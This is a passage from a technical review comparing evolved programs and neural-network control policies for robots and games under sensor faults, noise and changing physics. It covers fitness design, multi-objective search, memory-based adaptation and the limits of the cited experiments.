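where x is the list of 28 inputs, w gives each input a weight, τ is a threshold, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The first rule decides the action with probability g₁ and the second with probability (1 − g₁)g₂. An artificial neuron computes its output with the same formula for g. The neural policy is also tiny, with a single layer that connects the same 28 inputs to two outputs. Each policy has roughly 60 adjustable numbers for choosing actions, so the study compares two small networks with different wiring more than it compares code with a network.

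Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe longer survival as greater "long-term robustness", but they did not break any sensors or change the rules of the world after evolution. Longer survival in their trials therefore means better performance under the original conditions. A population that lasted longer in these trials could still collapse sooner if its agents stopped detecting carnivores.

### What differs besides the representation

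The experiments compare policies that differ in several ways at once.

| Comparison | What the test changed | Inputs in use | How the policies arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, blocked sensors | two sensors | program 2, network 29 | the program imitated the network |
| Racing, cautious network | the track | program 2, network 29 | imitation; reinforcement learning |
| Karel, small network | the size of the grid | similar local readings | program search; reinforcement learning |
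| Parking | the gap between cars | program a few, network all | program search; reinforcement learning |
| Wide maze | the size of the grid | program the whole map | evolution; reinforcement learning |
| Robot with a battery | arena, recharging or obstacles | the same for all | the same evolutionary method |
| Survival | nothing | the same 28 | evolution and similar learning rules |

Only the blocked-sensor test involves a sensor fault. The policies being compared have closely matched inputs and training only in the battery and survival experiments, where the "symbolic" policies are neural networks or close to it.

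The racing result can't be due to symbolic notation alone, because the steering program is equivalent to a network with one neuron. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a function that often limits its range. The Aalborg steering formula simplifies to a weighted sum of the last five `TrackPos` readings, with weights of −51.00, 49.93, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05 from newest to oldest. The simulator then clips the sum. A neuron with these weights would steer identically, whether or not the sensor worked.

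The accelerator program has an `if`, but the branch contributes little. When the researchers banned branches, the search produced a program that lapped CG-Speedway-1 in 1:01.60, 0.04 seconds slower than the program with branches. On Aalborg the difference was about six seconds. A very small network could therefore do almost everything the racing program does. The network in the experiment had three layers of 600 neurons, and it learned to drive very differently.

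The researchers also built their own knowledge into the search by giving it an outline that required PID controllers, which engineers have long used to keep machines steady. Without this outline, the search ran for twelve hours without finding a program that could finish a race. The network had no comparable guidance, so part of the program's sturdiness may come from the PID controller.

The result could also depend on the value that replaces a missing reading, which the paper does not specify. If a blocked `TrackPos` sensor returned −1 instead of zero, the program would act as though the car were at the right edge and steer fully left for the whole outage. The formula's first term would contribute 0.97, and the running sum would push the total past 1. The car would then probably leave the track much sooner, even with the same program and blocking rate.

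Some studies control more of these differences. In *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024) evolved both formulas and neural networks with the same population size and number of generations. The two performed comparably on a variety of control tasks, some with noisy or incomplete observations. But the noise was already present during evolution, so the experiment did not test how either kind of policy would react to a new fault. The two searches also used different evolutionary algorithms, because one has to build formulas and the other only adjusts weights.

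Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, varied only the top level of the policy. Their agents play video games using a set of neural skills, such as shooting enemies or fetching oxygen in a submarine game, and the top level selects the skill. They compared a neural top level, a set of rules, and a mixture in which rules narrow the options and a network chooses among them. All versions received the same list of objects on the screen. Overall, the agents coped better with simplified games than standard deep reinforcement learning did. But a language model wrote the rules from its knowledge of the game, while the neural top level learned from the score, so the versions differed in the source of their knowledge as well as its representation.

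### An experiment to isolate representation

Whether a policy is a program or a neural network could affect its fragility in two ways. A program might respond to a faulty sensor reading differently from a network that normally behaves the same. Searching for programs might also produce policies that behave differently from those found by searching for networks. Testing these possibilities requires separate experiments.

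Researchers could test how finished policies respond to sensor failure by evolving a racing program and training a network to copy it. Both would receive the same recent readings from the same two sensors. The researchers would train the network until its steering and acceleration almost matched the program's on normal laps, so that the two also drove with similar speed and caution. They would then block the same sensors at the same moments for both, and repeat the test with different values in place of the blocked readings.

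A difference in distance would then reflect how the two policies respond to readings outside their normal range. For example, the steering formula keeps the same slope however far the car is from the centre. A network trained only on cars near the centre doesn't have to, so if a false reading places the car at the edge, the network could respond more strongly than the formula, more weakly or in the wrong direction.

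To test the search, the researchers would evolve programs and networks from scratch with the same fitness episodes and number of evaluations. They could vary the available sensors (two or 29) and the reward (ordinary or cautious) separately. With two representations, this makes eight combinations, so 30 runs of each would require 240 searches. Smaller samples would take less computation but would be hard to interpret. Even if every program succeeded on a new track, ruling out a true success rate of 76% at the usual 5% level would take 11 runs, because 0.76¹¹ is just under 0.05.

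The tests would then apply sensor faults and changes to the track separately. They would report both the final score and how far each policy fell below its normal score, since the parking experiment shows that the two measures can favour different policies. If the copied network drove as far as the program but the separately evolved networks crashed sooner, the program's advantage would come from the search, and a better way of training networks might remove it.

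## Evolving policies under noise, faults and varied conditions

Evolution can't select for tolerance of faults that never occur, so researchers can add faults to the fitness test. Which policy is selected then depends on the faults they choose and how they combine each policy's scores.

### From several scores to one winner

Let J(π, f) be the average reward of policy π when the simulator applies fault f to the sensor readings before the policy receives them, with f = 0 for working sensors. The reward should come from the simulator's true state. If it came from the faulty readings, a robot with a dead front sensor might lose no points for hitting a wall.

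The simplest addition is random noise at every step. Noise favours policies that keep a wide margin or average several readings, but it does little to favour those that use a spare sensor. Random dropout favours those more, particularly if a sensor stays dead for a whole episode and waiting for the next reading doesn't help. Researchers can also run every policy under a fixed list of faults, such as "left sensor reads zero", which makes scores easy to compare. Or they can vary the surroundings instead of the sensors, for example by running each policy in several rooms.

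Average fitness weights each score by how often the fault occurs:

F_avg(π) = Σ_f p_f J(π, f),

where p_f is the share of episodes with fault f. Worst-case fitness uses only the lowest score:

F_worst(π) = min_f J(π, f).

Multi-objective fitness keeps the scores separate:

F(π) = (J(π, 0), J(π, 1), …, J(π, n)).

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. The search keeps the policies that no other policy dominates, which together form the Pareto front.

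Suppose policy A scores 100 with working sensors and 10 under a fault, while policy B scores 85 and 70. If the fault occurs in a share p of episodes, A averages 100 − 90p and B averages 85 − 15p. These are equal when 75p = 15, so A has the higher average until the fault rate passes 20%. Under worst-case fitness, B scores higher, 70 to 10, however rare the fault is. If the fault occurs once in a thousand runs, choosing B means scoring 15 points lower in each of the other 999. That loss may be worth accepting if a score of 10 means a wrecked robot, but not if it means a late delivery.

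Multi-objective search keeps both policies, so the designer can choose between them later. It can also keep compromises that selection on average fitness would discard. Suppose a policy C scores 90 in normal use and 35 under the fault. Its average at fault rate p is 90 − 55p, which is below the better of A and B at every fault rate. But neither A nor B dominates C, and C is the only one of the three that meets a requirement of at least 90 in normal use and at least 30 under the fault.

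Worst-case fitness can't guide selection if the test conditions include a fault that no policy can survive, because every policy then gets the same lowest score.

### A formula for every failure

A machine with few sensors has few enough combinations of sensor failures to list them all. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Practical Sensor Fault Tolerant Control* (Hirayama, 2007) does this for the Shaky Hand, a machine that automates a village fête game in which the player guides a loop along a bent wire without touching it. Motors move a plate along the wire, and four coils on the plate sense the wire. Two formulas convert the coil readings into the plate's sideways offset and its angle to the wire, which PID controllers use to steer.

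A failed coil can corrupt both numbers. Hirayama kept the PID controllers unchanged and used Cartesian genetic programming, run in advance on a computer model, to evolve replacement formulas that need only the remaining coils. The method assumes that a separate detector identifies the failure and switches to the right formulas.

Hirayama filmed the physical machine with every combination of working and dead coils that left at least one of the four working. This took 15 runs, one with no failure, four with one dead coil, six with two and four with three. The thesis reports that performance degraded but remained acceptable. Three dead coils should cause some loss, because one reading at a time can't determine both an offset and an angle.

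In a simulation with all coils working and no noise or friction, the plate strayed less than 0.04 millimetres sideways, while the coils sit 22.5 millimetres from its centre. An evolved offset formula can therefore be much less accurate than the original without causing a collision. The margin for errors in the angle is smaller, because the plate was briefly 37 degrees out of line at the sharpest bend, close to its limit of about 40.

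This approach does not reduce nominal performance, because the original formulas run until a coil fails. However, it depends on accurate fault detection. A false alarm would replace a good formula with a worse one, and a coil that drifts slowly might never trigger the switch. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 15 with four sensors to 255 with eight.

### One controller for working and broken sensors

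A single controller that works with and without the fault would need no detector. Zhang (2018), in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Robotic Controllers*, tried to evolve such a controller for a simulated robot that drives towards a light. Zhang used Cartesian genetic programming to evolve the connections and weights of small neural networks. Because the controllers were neural networks, the results are not direct evidence about readable programs, but they are relevant to designing fitness tests.

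The robot had eight light sensors spaced around its body and 1,200 time steps to reach a light 4.5 metres away, a trip that takes 900 steps at full speed. The fault made two of the sensors read zero. Zhang chose two because a single dead sensor was too easy to handle, since evolution could produce a good network with no connection to it.

Each network started from ten positions, and its fitness was its worst result. This was the longest time it took to reach the light or, if it ever failed to arrive, the greatest remaining distance. Measuring the distance allows early networks to improve before any can complete the task. Zhang evolved 30 networks with working sensors and 30 with the fault, then tested all 60 with and without the fault from ten new positions. The table gives the average rates of success within 1,200 steps.

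| Condition during evolution | Tested with all sensors working | Tested with two dead sensors |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 99% | 42% |
| Two dead sensors | 46% | 100% |

Some of the failures were only slow journeys. With 3,000 steps, the 42% rose to 73% and the 46% to 60%.

The average was 42%, but results varied widely among the 30 networks that evolved with working sensors. When the sensors failed, nine reached the light from every position and 15 never reached it. A designer could have evolved the networks without faults, tested the finished ones with the fault, and kept one of the nine. This takes much less computation than adding faults to every fitness test, but it works only if some fault-tolerant policies appear by chance.

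Networks evolved with dead sensors did very badly when the sensors worked, probably because a reading of zero contributes nothing, whatever weight the network gives it. Mutations can then change that weight without affecting fitness. When the sensor starts working, the arbitrary weight affects how the robot steers. A backup that is never tested during evolution decays in the same way.

Zhang next used multi-objective search, treating the time to reach the light with working sensors and the time with dead sensors as separate objectives. Five runs each produced a Pareto front, and Zhang took one compromise network from each. During evolution the fault had either lasted for a whole trial or not occurred, but in the tests it began at step 300 or 700. All five networks reached the light every time, including from new positions.

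The five networks did much worse when the dead sensors read 0.5 instead of zero. Four of them failed in all ten trials if this fault began at step 300. Two still failed in all ten if it began at step 700, when the robot should already have covered most of the distance. The networks had evolved to tolerate two particular sensors stuck at one particular value, rather than dead sensors in general.

Zhang also tested pairs of networks from the same fronts, one for working sensors and one for the fault, with a perfect detector to switch between them. Two pairs failed completely when the 0.5 fault began at step 300, and one failed completely when it began at step 700. When Zhang moved the light, a robot using another pair stood still in three of ten trials until its sensors failed. The second network then took over and drove it to the light.

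### The cost of a longer list

Each fault added to the list requires more test runs. If each of the robot's eight sensors can stick at a low, middle or high value, there are 24 single faults and 28 × 9 = 252 double faults, which makes 277 conditions including the one with no faults. At ten starting positions per condition, every policy needs 2,770 runs instead of the ten needed to test it without faults.

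Even with only two conditions, Zhang's multi-objective search required many more runs than the original search. The original search tested four new networks per generation from ten positions, or 40 runs. The multi-objective search tested 80 networks from ten positions under both conditions, or 1,600 runs. The second condition doubled the number of runs, and the larger population, which the search used to map the Pareto front, multiplied it by 20.

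Testing each policy on a few randomly chosen faults reduces computation. This works well for average fitness, because sampling adds noise to the scores without biasing them, but it works badly for worst-case fitness. If one of the 276 faults is fatal to a policy and the search samples ten of them, the sample misses the fatal fault about 96% of the time, so the policy's measured worst case is usually far too good. Testing all policies in a generation on the same sample makes the comparison fairer, but a fault outside the sample may still be fatal to the winner.

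How to summarise the scores matters too. Worst-case fitness treats two networks with the same slowest journey as equal, even if one is faster from the other nine positions. Zhang later replaced the worst time with

Σ t² / Σ t,

where t is the time from each starting position. This is an average that gives slow journeys more weight. Times of 910, 950 and 990 give 951.1, while times of 930, 950 and 970 give 950.3, so the more consistent network wins although the ordinary averages are equal.

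### Programs with built-in alternatives

A policy can also be prepared for sensor faults without simulating any during evolution. In *Adaptability analysis of genetic network programming with reinforcement learning*, Mabu, Tjahjadi and Hirasawa (2012) evolved programs that contain alternatives and choose among them while running. The programs steered a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot with eight distance sensors, along walls. Each program was a graph of 15 nodes. Eight compared a sensor reading with a threshold, six set the speed of a wheel, and one marked the start.

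In the plain version, every node has one function. In the extended version, each node has between two and five alternatives, so that the same node might test either sensor 1 or sensor 4. Each alternative has a value Q, which estimates the reward that follows from choosing it. The program chooses the alternative with the highest Q 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It then updates the value of its choice:

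Q ← Q + 0.9 (r + 0.3Q′ − Q),

where r is the reward and Q′ is the value of the next choice. For example, if Q is 100, the reward is zero and Q′ is 50, Q falls to 23.5 in one step. If sensor 1 breaks and the robot starts earning less, the value of testing sensor 1 soon falls below that of testing sensor 4, and the node switches. The program doesn't need to know which sensor has broken.

The random choices probably also help preserve the alternatives during evolution. With two alternatives per node, the one with the lower Q is still chosen about 5% of the time, so a bad alternative lowers fitness.

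After evolution, the researchers made one more sensor fail every 1,000 steps. A failed sensor returned zero, which this robot reads as open space. The table shows the average reward over ten runs.

| Dead sensors | Plain version | Two alternatives | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.224 | 0.198 | 0.188 | 0.147 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.143 | 0.162 | 0.136 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.098 |
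| 5 | 0.033 | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.067 |

The first sensor failure reduced the plain version's reward by 57%, but reduced the reward of the version with three alternatives by only 14%. However, the three alternatives also lowered the reward by 16% when every sensor worked, partly because the robot kept making random choices. They therefore raise average fitness only if the robot spends more than about 35% of its time with a failed sensor. Adding more alternatives helps with more failures up to a point, but also makes the search harder. With five, evolution produced programs that were weaker even before any sensor failed.

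The advantage was less consistent when sensors failed halfway through a run of 1,000 steps. With five dead sensors, four alternatives scored 0.123 and the plain version scored 0.064, but with one dead sensor the alternatives scored slightly lower than the plain version (0.121 compared with 0.131). Two alternatives did better with three dead sensors than with two, which suggests chance had a large effect on averages of ten runs.

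The reward could be wrong on a real robot with faulty sensors. The robot earns it only if at least one sensor reads above 100, meaning that a wall is near, and all of them read below 1,000, meaning that the robot isn't touching anything. Mabu and colleagues do not specify whether the simulator calculated this from the true or the faulty readings, but a real robot would have only the faulty ones. If the sensor facing a wall were dead, the robot could scrape along the wall, collect the full reward and learn to keep doing so.

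### Several corridors and a real robot

Reynolds's corridor vehicles showed that a controller can depend on the exact path it takes during evolution. Testing each program in several places is a direct remedy. In *Evolving Robust Robot Controllers for Corridor Following Using Genetic Programming*, Wyns, Bonte and Boullart (2010) averaged fitness over three corridor systems at a time. Their robot had distance sensors at the front, left and right, and its programs compared readings and thresholds to decide whether to move or turn. Fitness rewarded progress and a quick finish, and penalised collisions.

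The search moved to harder corridors every few generations. The standard schedule used three corridors of equal difficulty at a time. The mixed schedule combined easier and harder corridors, and the gradual schedule also mixed them but spent more generations on the hard ones. The researchers ran each search three times and tested the best controller in five unseen corridor systems.

| Schedule | Sensor noise | Generations | Population | New corridors completed | Collisions |
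|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 50 | 500 | 3 of 5 | 31 |
| Standard | no | 100 | 200 | 5 of 5 | 126 |
| Mixed | no | 50 | 300 | 5 of 5 | 25 |
| Mixed | yes | 50 | 300 | 2 of 5 | 25 |
| Gradual | yes | 50 | 300 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Gradual, continued | yes | 68 | 300 | 5 of 5 | 2 |

The results reported by Wyns and colleagues cast doubt on their claim that noise brought a significant improvement. Under the mixed schedule, the controller evolved with noise completed two new corridors, compared with five for the one evolved without it. The collision penalty was also higher in the noisy runs, so noise may not be the only cause of the difference. The good results with noise also involved the gradual schedule and 18 extra generations, which may have mattered more.

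To prepare for a real robot, the researchers added noise to the steering, allowed smaller turns, and increased the population and the number of generations. The resulting program had four collisions across all the simulated corridors. It performed slightly worse at first on the physical robot because the simulation had not included an error in the real sensors, whose readings rise again very close to a wall. This makes the wall seem to move away as the robot approaches. The researchers raised the program's lowest threshold from 75 to 100 millimetres, and the robot then drove through unfamiliar corridors successfully, although with slightly more collisions than in simulation.

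### Randomising what a policy should ignore

One argument for noise, which Wyns and colleagues take partly from work by Nick Jakobi and others, is that it stops evolution from exploiting coincidences that exist only in the simulator. Jakobi later developed this into a more systematic proposal for evolving robot controllers. The designer first decides which features of the simulator the controller should depend on. Every other feature changes at random from one trial to the next, so a controller that depends on it does well in some trials and badly in others. The features that should matter also vary, but only enough to cover the likely differences between the simulator and the real world. Fitness is then

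F(π) = (1/K) Σₖ J(π, ξₖ),

where ξₖ is the random set of features in trial k.

When the small robot's rooms all have white walls, brightness predicts a wall as well as distance does. If the simulator gives the walls a random shade in each trial, a rule that turns at bright surfaces starts hitting dark walls, while a rule that uses distance scores the same as before and takes over the population. Experimenters can also vary the physics, much as Kelly and colleagues did with CartPole.

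Making brightness uninformative during evolution protects the robot from grey walls but not from a broken distance sensor. It may even make a broken sensor more dangerous, because evolution has removed any use of brightness that could have served as a backup. To evolve such a backup, the designer would have to keep brightness informative and make the distance sensor fail in some trials. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether to treat brightness as misleading or as a useful backup.

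### Atari policies under several conditions

Berghegger and colleagues evolved graph policies that play Atari games from the screen image. They exposed the policies to several representative conditions during evolution to make them less fragile and to keep the search from settling on a poor solution. The policies' best scores were 21 in Pong, which is the maximum, 28 in Freeway and 223 in Bowling. The best reinforcement-learning scores in those games were 21, 34 and over 200.

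In 2018, Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues had already evolved programs that scored highly in Pong (20) and Freeway (28.2). Any benefit of varied conditions is therefore more likely to show in how reliably the policies play than in their best games. None of these scores involved a sensor fault.

The researchers also mapped the path of the search with a tool described in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022). At intervals, the tool records one program to represent the current state of the search, such as the best so far. It groups similar programs into a single location and draws arrows between successive locations, each weighted by how often the search made that move. If separate runs keep reaching the same location and rarely leave, that location is probably a strong local optimum.

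Berghegger and colleagues found strong local optima that acted as attractors, which supports the earlier suspicion that a population can get stuck with its first passable use of the inputs. Varying the conditions can weaken an attractor, because a program that does well in one situation may do badly in the next and lose its lead. Variation can't help if the same mediocre strategy works equally well in all conditions.

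### Language models as a source of backups

Random mutation has to assemble a backup from small changes, most of which are useless on their own. A language model could write one in a single edit, such as "if `front` is missing, use `spare`". It might propose this without encountering a fault, since much human-written robot code handles missing readings.

The method of Hu and colleagues looks well suited to evolving policies under sensor faults, because the model also receives images of how each policy behaves. On two standard control tasks, its policies performed about as well as those from proximal policy optimization. If some test episodes included a dead sensor, the images would show the robot driving into a wall, and the model could add a rule to prevent it. But neither this work nor the language-model evolution of Guo and colleagues seems to have included sensor faults. The 14 games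 that Gumin and colleagues use to compare search methods would be convenient for testing them, because all the policies are written in the same small programming language and the same list of faults could be used across many games.

A language model makes a backup easier to find, but selection still favours keeping the backup only if sensors fail in some test episodes.

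## Policies that use memory to adapt while running

When a sensor reading is missing, a second sensor can sometimes supply the same information. A stateful policy can also estimate the missing value from past readings it has stored, and can use those readings to detect that something has changed.

### Predicting the next reading

Suppose the small robot drives straight towards a wall at 0.5 metres per second and reads its distance sensor ten times a second. Each reading should be 5 centimetres shorter than the one before. A program can predict each reading by subtracting 5 centimetres from its previous prediction, then compare the result with the actual reading. If the sensor sticks at 2 metres, the gap grows by 5 centimetres per step, so an alarm set at 12 centimetres goes off at the third step.

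This works only if the prediction doesn't follow the faulty sensor. If the program restarts its prediction from the newest reading each time, the gap stays at 5 centimetres and the alarm never goes off. But a prediction that ignores new readings drifts from the true value even when the sensor works, so a practical program has to combine its previous prediction with the new reading.

The alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The reading would also stay at 2 metres if the motors had failed or the wheels were slipping on a waxed floor. A wheel-speed sensor would distinguish a failed motor from a stuck distance sensor, but it wouldn't distinguish slipping wheels from a stuck distance sensor.

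If the reading disappears, the program can estimate the distance from the last position and speed:

estimated distance = last distance − speed × time since the last reading.

Both cases in the table start from a last reading of 2 metres and a stored speed of 0.5 metres per second. In one case the robot's actual speed is 0.55 metres per second, and in the other it speeds up by 0.1 metres per second every second.

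| Time without readings | Estimate | True distance at 0.55 m/s | True distance if speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 1 s | 1.50 m | 1.45 m | 1.45 m |
| 2 s | 1.00 m | 0.90 m | 0.80 m |
| 3 s | 0.50 m | 0.35 m | 0.05 m |

A wrong speed makes the error in the estimate grow in proportion to time, while an unnoticed acceleration makes it grow with the square of time. The robot turns when the estimate falls below 0.5, after about three seconds, which is early enough if the speed was wrong but probably too late if the acceleration went unnoticed. Repeating the last reading of 2 metres would be worse, because the robot would never turn.

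The policy may calculate the stored speed from earlier positions. If each distance reading has a random error of 1 centimetre, a speed calculated from two readings a tenth of a second apart has an error of about 14 centimetres per second. Using readings a full second apart reduces the error to about 1.4 centimetres per second, but the calculated speed lags behind the true speed when the robot speeds up or slows down.

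### A four-legged robot that loses a leg

If evolution can assemble such calculations from registers, nobody has to write them by hand. AutoRobotics-Zero, the method that Kelly and colleagues used for their four-legged robot, starts with two-part programs. The first part runs once per episode and fills the registers with evolved constants. The second runs at every control step and computes the motor commands. The registers keep their contents between steps.

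A program can contain up to six further functions, which evolve along with it. Each call compares two numbers and runs the function only if the first is smaller, so the program can switch code on and off as the contents of its registers change. Each function has its own memory, which starts at zero and lasts for the whole episode.

The simulated robot has three motors in each leg. Its 37 sensor readings give the angle and speed of every joint and the position, orientation and velocity of the body. At a random moment in an episode of up to ten seconds, all the motors in one randomly chosen leg stop producing force, and the leg swings loosely. The policy receives no signal of the failure and no reward signal while it runs. The sensors keep working, so the policy can detect the failure from correct readings.

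The reward at each step is

1 − 2|v − 1| − ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖,

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and aₜ is the list of motor commands. The second term penalises any departure from 1 metre per second, and the third penalises jerky commands. A robot that stands still loses a point at every step, but it never falls. This matters because the search had two objectives, reward and the number of steps before a fall, and multi-objective selection would have preserved motionless robots for their stability. Kelly and colleagues therefore gave zero on both objectives to any policy that lasted more than 400 steps with a reward below 50.

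It took 20 runs of evolution to find a policy that walked smoothly and coped with the loss of any leg. Runs that reached a reward between 500 and 600 typically produced policies with one of two flaws. Some could cope with losing any one of three legs but not the fourth, and others could cope with losing any leg but moved their legs too rapidly for a real robot. Only runs that included the conditional functions produced a policy that could cope with the loss of any leg.

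For comparison, the researchers trained a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a neural network with a learned memory. They repeatedly tried random changes to the weights and moved the weights in the direction that raised the reward. They only had time for a million trials, by which point the best network had reached a reward of 360 and the best evolved program had reached 570.

In the final test, the best policy of each kind ran for 100 episodes per leg. The evolved program scored higher than both networks whichever leg broke, and also when none did. It did worst when the front-left leg broke, and in sample runs it then stayed upright but had trouble moving forward. The feed-forward network kept walking after losing the back-right leg but fell after losing any other. The LSTM walked better than the feed-forward network with all four legs working, but fell whichever leg broke.

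The LSTM's failure shows that having memory is not enough, since the search must also find a good way to use it. Longer training or a different method might still have produced an LSTM that could handle a broken leg. The evidence for the evolved program is also limited, because its success comes from the best of 20 runs.

### From 37 readings to four states

The sensors affect the successful policy through a single number. At each step, the program calculates

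z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₇x₃₇,

where the x's are the readings and the w's are weights in a register, which can change during the run. It then compares z with two other stored numbers, p and q. If z is above both or below both, that makes two states. If z lies between them, the state depends on which of p and q is larger, which makes four. The readings have no other influence on the motor commands.

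The values of p and q rise and fall in a steady rhythm that hardly changes when a leg breaks. Kelly and colleagues compare it to central pattern generators, the nerve circuits that produce rhythmic movements in animals. While the robot walks normally, z also has a regular pattern, and the four states follow one another in a stable cycle. When a leg breaks, z changes but the rhythm of p and q continues, which disrupts the cycle. The rhythm thus serves as a standard to compare the readings with, much as the predicted distance does for the small robot. The researchers conjecture that the disrupted cycle triggers the change of gait. The motor commands and the sequence of functions that the program runs do change immediately after a break.

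A sensor fault would also affect the policy through z, because an error e in reading i shifts z by wᵢe. If the shift doesn't move z past p or q, the policy acts exactly as it would have without the error. A larger error could produce a sequence of states like the one that follows a broken leg, and the robot might then change its gait even though all four legs were sound. The leg-breaking test doesn't measure how likely this is.

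### A cart-pole whose physics change

Because simulating the robot is slow, Kelly and colleagues ran further experiments on their version of CartPole, in which the track angle, friction and motor force change during an episode. The motor force varies between half and twice its normal strength. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and each change happens either suddenly at a random step between 200 and 800 or gradually within that period. The policy receives a reward of at most 1 per step, when the pole is exactly vertical, so a total of about 800 means that it kept the pole up until the changes had ended.

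Programs and LSTMs that had learned to perform well under the standard task's fixed conditions did not cope well with any of the changes. When the search included the changes, both methods found policies that adapted. The programs handled sudden changes better, scoring close to 1,000 on every test. The best LSTM did better with gradual ones, beating the programs on the tilting track and at least matching them on the other tests.

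The researchers also evolved programs that had to clear their registers at every step. Those programs failed to reach 800 when all three properties changed gradually at once, but succeeded when the changes were sudden. A fixed rule can therefore handle a sudden change without detecting it, so only the gradual test is good evidence that memory helps.

One of the successful programs for gradual changes has four lines:

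```
s0 = a*s2 + action
s1 = s0 + s1 + b*action + (weighted sum of readings)
s2 = s0 + c*s1
action = s0 + (another weighted sum of readings)
```

On the right-hand side, `action` is the force from the previous step. The second line adds the latest readings to a running total, much like the integral term of a PID controller. Kelly and colleagues show mathematically that the whole program is a generalised PID controller. The program needs 25 arithmetic operations per step, compared with more than 9,000 for the LSTM.

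In all these tests, the successful policies had evolved under the kinds of change they later faced. The paper's supplement reports a preliminary attempt to evolve adaptive policies without that exposure. The researchers evolved programs on the standard CartPole but set the cart's position and the pole's angle to zero before the program received them. They also added noise to the motor force. The noise had an average that drifted between −2 and 2, while the commands range only from −1 to 1. The resulting programs averaged at least 700 on every gradual change, although they had encountered none of these changes during evolution. LSTMs trained in the same way did not adapt to all of the changes.

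Kelly and colleagues suggest that hidden readings and an unreliable motor force a policy to build a better internal model of how its actions affect the cart. The results on the tilting track may have a simpler explanation. The tilt changes the angle at which the pole balances, and a program that evolved without the angle as an input can't have learned to depend on it. The two hidden readings were missing throughout evolution, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a sensor works at first and then fails.

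### Memory written as equations

De Vries and colleagues gave their evolved formulas a different kind of memory. Each policy has two internal variables. Evolution produces an equation for how fast each variable changes and a formula that turns the variables into an action. Sensor readings affect the action only through these variables.

One task is to move a mass on a spring to a target position while the policy can measure the mass's position but not its speed. The best policy is

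u = 0.45(a₁ + x*)
rate of change of a₁ = 2a₂ − u + x*
rate of change of a₂ = −a₂ − 0.99u + y,

where u is the force, x* the target, y the measured position, and a₁ and a₂ the memory. Apart from random disturbances, the spring makes the mass accelerate at u − y. The last equation pulls a₂ towards y − 0.99u, which is almost exactly the acceleration with its sign reversed. The second equation adds up a₂ over time, and acceleration added up over time gives speed. The memory therefore contains a smoothed estimate of the missing speed, with its sign reversed, so the force opposes the motion and the mass settles instead of oscillating.

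The best memoryless formula for this task was u = 0.75x* − 0.11, which doesn't use the position reading. It applies a constant force that roughly suits the target and does nothing to stop the oscillation.

The table shows how the best policy from 20 runs of each method scored on fresh trials. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The acrobot is a pair of linked rods that the policy must swing above a certain height, and the reactor is a chemical tank that the policy must keep at a set temperature. The neural networks also had memory.

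| Task | Formulas with memory | Formulas without memory | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring, noisy readings | −49.7 | −57.3 | −48.9 |
| Mass on a spring, speed hidden | −63.4 | −903.4 | −72.8 |
| Mass on a spring, physics varied | −45.6 | −110.3 | −47.8 |
| Acrobot, noisy readings | −112.8 | −115.3 | −98.5 |
| Acrobot, speed hidden | −110.2 | −250.0 | −101.5 |
| Reactor, physics varied | −845.3 | −1,059.3 | −1,017.7 |

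Memory helped greatly on the acrobot when the policy couldn't measure the speed, but made little difference when it could. It also helped when the spring's strength and the friction varied from trial to trial. These are the best results, and not every run did as well. With varied physics, most runs produced a policy with memory that beat every policy without it, but some produced one that was worse than all of them. De Vries and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the much larger number of possible programs when evolution has to find three formulas instead of one.

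The best policy for the reactor was also tested under changed conditions after evolution. It kept the reactor's temperature near the set value when the material flowing in grew steadily warmer, and when the noise on both temperature sensors rose to four times the level used during evolution. Noise at that level is a sensor fault that was absent during evolution, but the evidence is a single illustrated run. Memory is well suited to this fault because random errors partly cancel when a variable adds them up, though it would not remove a constant offset.

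### Shared memory in program teams

Programs in a team can read and write the same memory, so one can overwrite a value that another needs. Djavaherpour (2025), in *Optimizing Genetic Programming Agents with TPG and Memory Structures*, studied this problem in tangled program graphs, the kind of team that navigated the Doom labyrinth. In the original design, the entire population shares one memory that is never cleared. Teams can therefore pass on useful information, but teams that perform badly can also leave data that affects the others.

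The tests used CartPole, the acrobot and a swinging pendulum with all speed readings removed, so a team had to store positions and work out the speeds from them. Djavaherpour compared the original design with versions that cleared the memory before each new team or before each episode, and with a version that had no memory. Teams without memory failed on all three tasks and ran the most instructions per decision. Clearing the memory before every episode gave the best average score for a given number of generations and used fewer instructions than the original design.

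Clearing the memory required the software to evaluate teams one at a time so that they would not interfere with one another, and it therefore completed far fewer generations per hour. For the same computing time, the original design scored better. The thesis then develops a version in which each team has its own memory, initialized with evolved constants instead of zeros.

All the missing readings were absent from the start, as in the CartPole supplement. The relevance to faults is indirect. If bad values from other teams can lower a score, bad values from a broken sensor can too, and clearing the memory between episodes at least keeps those values from carrying over to the next.

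### Learning after evolution

A controller can also adapt by changing its own weights during a run, which is called plasticity. Kelly's *Advisor CV* lists a 2025 paper from the same laboratory on plasticity in genetic programming agents. In *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?*, Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues (2025) tested plasticity in an evolved neural network that steered a small simulated robot through a T-shaped maze. The robot had to turn right at the junction if a light was on and left if it was off.

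Evolution took place in bright surroundings. When the researchers cut the background light to a tenth, the robot's light sensors gave unfamiliar readings and it ended far from its goal. They then switched on Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active together. The rate of learning was

0.002 × max(0.2, F),

where F is the robot's current fitness. After each run, the network returned to its evolved weights.

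| Condition | Final distance from the goal, left turn | Final distance from the goal, right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, no learning | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dim, no learning | 0.39 | 0.54 |
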